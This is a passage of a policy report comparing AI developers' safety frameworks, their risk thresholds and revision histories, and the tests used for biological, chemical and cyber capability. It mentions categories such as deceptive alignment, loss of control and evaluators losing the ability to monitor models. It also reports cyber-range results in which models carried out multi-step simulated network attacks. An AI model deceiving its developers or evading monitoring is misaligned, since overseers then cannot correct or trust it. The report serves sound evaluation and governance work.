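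The proposal would also leave the cyber threshold classified, so a developer could have more confidence in the result but would be no better able to predict it. The Federation's second recommendation does more for predictability. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that contains CAISI, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A rural hospital or regional power company could then find out whether it qualified for early access and, if not, what it would need to change.

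## Developers' safety frameworks as a source of risk categories

The White House keeps its framework private, but the leading AI developers have been publishing theirs since 2023. In a safety framework, a developer lists the dangers it tests its models for, the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards will be. Companies wrote the first frameworks to govern their own releases. Legislators later adopted much of the vocabulary, and California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework.

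### How company policies entered the law

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed what it called responsible scaling policies, which tie a developer's safeguards to its models' capabilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed late that year. Google DeepMind was the third developer to publish one, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

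GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had catalogued the frameworks' common elements in 2024, which gave legislators something close to a template.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both refer back to developers' safety frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to "consider" a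 pause can hardly break that promise, so the fines may encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

Some developers now separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is meant to satisfy the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) still calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including the parts that go beyond the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and the company addresses SB 53 in a separate document. Readers therefore have to check which document a promise is in to know whether a regulator can enforce it.

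### Four current frameworks compared

OpenAI's legal framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for "misaligned" models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

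Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) covers CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Its cover has no date, but METR's list, compiled after late September 2025, still includes Meta's previous framework, which suggests that version 2 came out later.

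| Framework | Biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Tier 2: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Tier 3: helping an expert create a dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process for a biological threat without human help | Tier 2: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws. Tier 3: doing this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or running novel attacks from a high-level goal | No release until safeguards bring the remaining risk within acceptable levels |
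| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher: replacing the scarce specialists needed for novel weapons | None | Maintain content filters, access controls and security; extend them to more uses at the higher threshold |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A written safety case and internal approval before general release; a recommended level of security |
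| Meta, version 2 | Spreading known medium-impact weapons to less skilled actors, or helping skilled groups with high-impact or novel ones | Making devastating attacks much cheaper, automating the discovery of serious flaws, or scaling up fraud | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower"; at the top level, limits on further development too |

Of the four developers in the table, only Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy, yet the hacking ability of its model Mythos helped prompt Executive Order 14409. A legislator who had copied Anthropic's list would have left out cyber, the one domain the order uses as its test. Anthropic does say that the policy isn't comprehensive and that it handles other risks and legal duties elsewhere.

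All four frameworks include biological and chemical weapons, but they cover the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN less thoroughly. Anthropic and Meta have no nuclear or radiological threshold. OpenAI's legal framework includes both in its definition, but the company principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A law that requires developers to assess "CBRN" risk may therefore lead to serious assessments of only biological and chemical risks.

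The frameworks' wording also differs in how much it leaves to judgement. One of Meta's cyber scenarios involves flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. Evaluators who disagreed about that figure could at least cite evidence. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" contains no number, so evaluators would first have to agree on what "severe" means.

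Most of the thresholds specify a baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI, and Meta's cyber scenarios use a similar baseline. If a developer compared each model with last year's, every step might look small even as the total help available to a novice became very large. A fixed baseline prevents this, and regulators could easily adopt one.

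### How the lists have changed

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the whole revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The new version required a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits these tests poorly because opinions shift slowly and it is hard to isolate what changed them. In its 2026 document, OpenAI gives a more practical reason for treating manipulation differently, saying that monitoring a model after release may catch influence operations better than testing it beforehand.

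OpenAI announced the change when it published the new version of its Preparedness Framework, and outside experts could only comment afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that some welcomed the clearer categories and others objected, and noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had "downgraded and excluded" key risk areas and that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

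Thirteen months later, manipulation was back in OpenAI's legal framework, apparently because the European code names it. The company calls its approach to the risk "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers for it, so the category has no threshold.

Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. This category covers models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which quotes a company representative on new tests for this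 that include human participants. The two companies had access to much the same research but drew opposite conclusions, which suggests that the choice depended partly on what each thought a framework was for.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, in April 2026, added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels and merged misalignment with automated research. It was the only version published without a press release, although the company added a note to its old announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, after which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the new text. It does not name these bodies or set a notice period.

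Meta added loss of control as a risk category in the second version of its framework. Its researchers found that many ways of losing control of a model involve the same few failures, so they define the outcomes by those failures instead of trying to list every catastrophe that might follow. The two failures are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta's tests for including a risk closely resemble OpenAI's. The outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

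Meta's director of alignment and risk is responsible for updating the framework, under the chief AI officer. The same two executives assign each model's risk level and decide whether to release it. They therefore both draft and apply the criteria, a double role similar to the NSA director's under the executive order.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has the longest and best-documented revision record. It issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months of that period. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice, but it does record what changed.

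Some of the changes to Anthropic's framework followed the company's own lapses. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but a company usually can't extend a deadline that a regulator has set.

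In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also downgraded a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" for further testing. It no longer believed that the ability, at the level first chosen, justified those safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry recommendations alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less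 safe, but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The threshold for automated research shows that even a carefully worded criterion is hard to keep stable. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster overall progress or only more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant faster overall progress. In July the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

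Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

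Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's direction and the other a single model. But the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. A finding about models that don't exist yet leaves it unclear whether that requirement applies. A regulator that adopted the threshold would have to decide whether to apply it to a model or a company.

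### Clauses that depend on rivals

Suppose two models can give a novice the same help with a dangerous pathogen, but only one developer filters such requests. A determined user will go to the other developer's model, so the filter prevents little harm but still blocks some legitimate biologists. The developer might reasonably conclude that the filter is no longer justified. Companies call this reasoning "marginal risk", because it considers only the risk that one more model adds.

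In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As part of its ordinary assessment of whether a model is safe enough to release, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker protection. It leaves this factor out of release assessments for models that could accelerate AI research, but it can lower the recommended security for any domain on similar grounds.

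Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will wait until it can match them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one. When competitors' weak protections are a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its assessment.

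Marginal risk is a sound way to estimate the effect of a single release, and Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it showed that weaker models could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit. It is weaker as a general rule, because once one developer removes its filter, a second can cite that to justify removing its own, and a third can then cite both. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

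These clauses also make a threshold less predictable, because a company can't know what its rivals will release. A regulator could remove this problem by binding every developer. The developers partly agree. Anthropic writes that having third parties oversee every relevant developer would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Google DeepMind says some of its safeguards will do little for society unless the whole field adopts them.

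### Scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, tested how much these twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored every framework on each criterion and published a quotation and a reason for each score.

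Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the shortfall without scientific breakthroughs. The gap was widest in governance, where the best combined practice scored 75% and the median company 20%. In risk analysis, even the best combination scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

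Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Their safeguards against loss of control were mostly research plans. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

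The researchers scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, not whether it was a good one or whether the company kept it, so a cautious company with a short document would score badly. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and a different view of good risk management would produce different percentages. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The most important finding for regulators, which depends less on the exact scoring, is that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

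### Whether regulators should borrow the categories

Developers have an advantage in writing lists of risk categories because they can test models that nobody else has seen and learn early which capabilities they can measure. Their thresholds for biological weapons distinguish between helping a novice make a known agent and helping an expert design a new one, which is far more useful than a statute that refers only to "dangerous" models. A regulator can also compare twelve frameworks and take the best clause from each. If one company already follows a practice, its competitors can't easily claim that it is impossible.

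The main argument against taking risk categories from developers' safety frameworks is the frameworks' revision record. The company chose the timing of every change, and none of the procedures described here gives outsiders a right to object beforehand. OpenAI's legal framework commits it to publish a list of material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of an update, so the explanation can come after the change. Many of the changes were still sensible, and a fixed list would have been worse.

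Criteria that a company writes for itself are highly predictable to that company, which knows its own plans, but much less predictable to competitors, customers and regulators. When a law enforces the current version of a developer's framework, the developer can also change its own legal exposure by editing the document.

The names of the main risk domains in developers' frameworks have been fairly stable, and biological risk appears in all four current frameworks. The thresholds have changed much more, and the clauses about rivals make them depend on events outside the company. It would therefore make sense for a public authority to fix the domains and the baseline, let developers propose the technical detail, and require notice and reasons before a threshold changes. The authority would still need its own way of finding new dangers, because the frameworks scored worst on finding them.

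## Turning a threshold into a test in biology, chemistry and cyber

To apply a threshold such as "significant help for a novice", someone has to turn it into tasks, decide what tools and how much time the model gets, set the score that counts as crossing the threshold, and interpret the result. Changing any of these choices can change the outcome, so similar models can be classified differently even if legislators leave the wording unchanged for years.

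### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most developers define their lower biological threshold by the uplift a model gives to people with little training. The direct way to measure that uplift is to test such people in a laboratory, with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025.

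Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

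The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures even when they didn't finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

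Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that doubled novices' success rate. The best estimate of 1.4 is below that threshold, but the range extends past two, so the data don't rule out a doubling. The models would pass if the agency had to prove a doubling, but fail if the developer had to prove there was none.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but the size needed is hard to know beforehand. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the main measure, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

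The researchers also had to adjust their own criteria. On the second day they added an easier standard for moving on from the opening task, because few people were meeting the original one. After the sessions ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, since the materials they had supplied made the higher amount unrealistic. They made that change before learning which group each participant belonged to, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one result. Regulators could likewise revise a test before they see how the next model scores on it.

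The trial has other limits as a guide to danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. But the participants may have got less out of the models than a practised user would. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are also well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

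Time is the biggest obstacle to using such trials for review. The sessions alone took eight weeks, longer than the 30 days of early access in the US executive order, and the results came out six months after the last session. A reviewer could use such a trial to check whether quicker tests predict real outcomes, but not to decide on a model that a company wants to release next month.

### Known weapons and novel ones

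Developers rely on those quicker tests for release decisions and describe them in a system card, a document published with each new model. Anthropic's cards from autumn 2026 apply the two weapons thresholds in its policy under the names "CB-1" (helping people with basic technical training to produce known weapons) and "CB-2" (replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the most detail on how the company gets from these words to a verdict. For known weapons it ran three kinds of automated test and set a score for each that it would consider notable:

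- On two long planning tasks in virology the line was 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- On virology questions with images, human experts averaged about 0.22, and the model scored 0.58.
- On a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for one target in ten. Even the lower level of concern required all ten.

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. The scoring can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

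None of these scores settled whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the CB-1 threshold. The company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model does. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had already put in that category. The safeguards were already in place, so little depended on the answer. A regulator deciding whether to impose them for the first time would have faced a much harder decision with a score of 0.81 and a cutoff of 0.80.

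Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold for novel weapons, although it did well on the automated tests. One test asked it to predict and design biological sequences, a task that 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field had also attempted. The model scored above the 75th percentile of that group, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the best of them. It also scored above the company's cutoff on a test of predicting how altered virus shells behave. Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for developing a new weapon.

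The company based its decision mainly on what people reported after working with the model. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few experts in the world could offer. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes only a specialist would catch. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also concluded that most of the determination depends on these human-run exercises.

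One of those exercises suggested that the threshold had been crossed. Five teams, each made up of a biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, which is close to what the CB-2 threshold describes. Planning a defence on paper is far from building a weapon, so the company's verdict may still be right, but another reviewer could have reached the opposite verdict from the same evidence and threshold wording.

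The wording had also changed a few months earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the new text as a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists it as an "updated threshold". The new version looks harder to cross, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The change mattered in June, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but fell short of CB-2. The company called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it would have been even harder to defend under the older text.

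### The verdicts on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

The June and September verdicts were carried over to later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, puts the model in CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2.

Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but as with a moving baseline for uplift, it can miss a large total gain made in many small steps. The safeguards also no longer follow strictly from the thresholds. Anthropic said that neither Opus 5.5 nor the Fable models had reached CB-2, but it gave them all the same expanded biological safeguards, beyond those it applied to weaker CB-1 models. This is cautious and probably good for safety, but if such a system were law, a developer couldn't tell from the thresholds which safeguards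 it needed.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that it did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a new exercise with 32 participants in two research scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how new its ideas were.

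Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The question is fair because the estimate of working days nearly doubled without triggering it, and it is unclear whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 6 would have been enough. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He thinks this usually gives good decisions, but he is less confident that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

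Expert judgement is hard to avoid because nobody can run a realistic test of building a new biological weapon. But the judges can commit to a rule beforehand. Before testing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have written down which combination of ratings would lead it to declare the threshold crossed, and it would then have had to explain any departure from that rule. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they registered their main measure before the trial began.

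### Chemistry

Anthropic's two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but there is much less evidence on chemistry. All the automated weapons tests in the Mythos 5.1 card are biological. The chemical evidence came from red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they get. Two experts did this work for Mythos Preview in April, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card.

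On a small panel, one dissenting rating can change the result. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the company's scale. Another found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. If a regulator had only those three ratings, the median would be 3 and the average 2, so whether the model counted as expert-level would depend on which of the two the regulator used. The experts may also have been measuring different things, because each rated a scenario they had developed with the model.

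Anthropic runs an organic chemistry benchmark, but it reports the results as evidence of a useful scientific skill and doesn't tie them to a weapons threshold. CAISI hasn't published a score or pass mark from its work on chemical weapons either.

There are practical reasons to merge biology and chemistry under one threshold. In both, someone with technical training has to choose an agent, get materials, make it and spread it, and a developer can use the same filters and access controls against both. Once the two are merged, biology takes most of the testing effort because of the danger of contagion. But the obstacles differ. A pathogen multiplies by itself, while a chemical attacker has to produce and deliver the whole quantity, so a reviewer can learn little from a model's score on virology questions about how much it would help with a nerve agent. A merged threshold can therefore give the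 impression that both domains have been tested. A law could keep the single threshold but require a separate finding, with supporting evidence, for each domain.

The developer xAI set a simpler criterion in its August 2025 risk management framework. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, including those about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone with the list of questions can check whether a model meets that limit, and a developer knows the limit in advance.

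A limit on the share of dangerous questions a model answers measures its safeguards rather than its capability. A model with expert knowledge of chemistry can pass by refusing 96% of the questions, while a much weaker model fails if it answers 10% of them, even when its answers are useless. A passing score therefore doesn't show how much harm the model could do if someone found a way around the refusals, or removed them from a model whose weights are public. The score also depends on which questions the test includes. A developer can lower the share answered by adding crude requests that any model would refuse, without making its model more likely to refuse subtle ones.

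Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous, that the biosecurity group regularly runs on models from ten developers. SecureBio had already found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This change made the model more helpful, but it also shows that a refusal score from launch day may be out of date a few weeks later.

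SecureBio tracks harmless prompts as well as hazardous ones. Doing the same would fix another weakness in a limit like xAI's, which a model can meet by refusing everything, even though that makes it useless to biologists.

### Cyber attack exercises and how fast models outgrew them

Cyber is easier to test realistically than biology or chemistry, because a simulated company network behaves much like a real one and testing on it harms nobody. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results from such tests, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

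AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. The first is a large set of separate tasks, each of which requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The second is the "cyber range", a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

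AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both attacks. It finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. Several stronger models have come out since.

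Models had also solved nearly all of the separate tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model had been solving all the basic ones since at least February. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted a limit on its effort. Specialists call a test "saturated" when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them or show how far their abilities exceed the test.

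AISI tracks the trend by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the length by eight and the second by about 34. An agency that chose a two-year revision schedule based on the November estimate would have found its test far too easy well before the next revision.

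The estimates are rough, because experts had timed little more than a third of the tasks, the times for the rest were informed guesses, and the results for long tasks depend on those same six. But the direction is clear, and AISI notes that METR's separate measurements for general software work show a similar pace.

Results from a cyber range are harder to compare with a threshold written in words. OpenAI's highest cyber tier concerns attacks on many hardened critical systems, while AISI's ranges were small networks with no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside. Finishing both ranges therefore doesn't show that a model meets OpenAI's description. A model that fails might have succeeded with more time, so failure doesn't show that it is safe. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which will be closer to OpenAI's description but will make new scores difficult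 to compare with old ones.

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the company uses its cyber test results directly to decide on safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. It saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", but still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. A developer subject to someone else's judgement would want to know how wide that margin has to be and what conditions would end it.

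### Chance near the line

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks. A 50% threshold would have separated them, but the gap between them is only slightly larger than the one between GPT-5.5 (71.4%) and Mythos Preview (68.6%), which was within the margin of error.

A worked example shows how much luck can matter. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least half of 40 tasks, and suppose this model would solve 45% of all tasks of that kind if anyone could run them all. It should be below the line. On average it solves 18 of the 40, but sometimes the draw of tasks happens to suit it. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it solves 20 or more is

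P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(40−k), for k from 20 to 40, ≈ 0.32

So it crosses the threshold about one time in three. A model with a true rate of 55% should cross, but it falls short about 21% of the time. If its developer may run the test three times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the model has about an even chance of falling short.

Adding tasks makes the test much more reliable. With 400 tasks and the same 50% line, the model with a true success rate of 45% crosses only about one time in 40. But long, realistic tasks are expensive to build, which is why AISI had only six of the longest kind and two cyber ranges.

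A reviewer who can't run more tasks can put a margin around the threshold. With 40 tasks, the agency could restrict a model that solves 26 or more, clear one that solves 14 or fewer, and order further tests for anything in between. A model exactly at the threshold would then have about a 4% chance of being restricted and the same chance of being cleared. The 45% model would be restricted less than 1% of the time, but it would need further testing about 86% of the time, so the law also has to set a time limit for that testing.

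Whether an agency should accept more false alarms or more missed dangers depends on the harm. For a model that might help start an epidemic, it may prefer to restrict everything above 14 and accept many false alarms. That choice is legitimate, but it sets a different threshold from 50%, and developers should be able to read that threshold in the rule.

Testing several domains raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a review covers four independent domains, and each test has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model. A safe model would pass all four tests about 81% of the time (0.95^4), so the review would flag it at least once about 19% of the time. To bring the overall rate down to 5%, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate in each domain to about 1.3%, and with the same number of tasks it would then miss dangerous models more often.

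Scores in real domains aren't independent, because a model that is good at planning and research will tend to score higher in all of them. This would usually lower the 19% figure. Frequent releases raise the chance of a false alarm. Anthropic published system cards for three new models in the ten weeks from 1 September, and three models with four independent tests each would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

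### Keeping results comparable

When a test changes, the simplest protection is to give it a version number and record what changed, as software developers do. Anthropic did part of this when it updated its virology question test to suit newer models. It ran older models on both versions and published the results. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. The company doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models were far above the expert average. But if the law had set a threshold of 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

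An agency could require the same overlap for every new version of a test, with the old and new versions both run on several existing models before the new one takes effect. It could then adjust the passing score to keep it at about the same level of ability, as examination boards do when one year's paper is harder than the last. A developer halfway through training would also need to know which version will apply to its model. One workable rule would be to apply the version in force when the developer notifies the agency.

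Test results depend as much on how much effort the model is allowed as on the questions. The amount of text a model may read and write during a task, counted in tokens, roughly measures how long it can think and try things. AISI limits its separate tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million, and thinks that performance would keep improving beyond that. In the earlier range study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

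Whether a model meets a threshold such as "can complete an attack that would take an expert a day" depends on the budget for running it and the tools it is given, since a better program for steering the model can also raise its score. Testing at a low fixed budget gives a clean trend but may clear a model that a patient attacker could use. It makes sense to report two figures, one at a fixed budget for comparison with earlier models and one at the highest budget a serious attacker could plausibly afford, and to apply the decision threshold to the second. The higher budget needs regular revision because the price of running models keeps changing.

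Models can also learn a test's answers during training. The biological sequence tests in Anthropic's cards use unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, so Anthropic is confident that the models hadn't trained on it. An agency can keep such tasks secret and still publish how many there are, how much effort is allowed and what the passing score is. It can also release tasks when it retires them, so that outside researchers can check whether they were good tests.

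Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the model tested and the tools it had. AISI tested an earlier and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both ranges. AISI concluded that capability can jump sharply without a new release. In Anthropic's tests, the experts who judged Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version with its refusal training removed, so that refusals wouldn't hide its abilities. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse weaknesses than the finished model, and those weaknesses were the company's main reason for deciding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in that decision.

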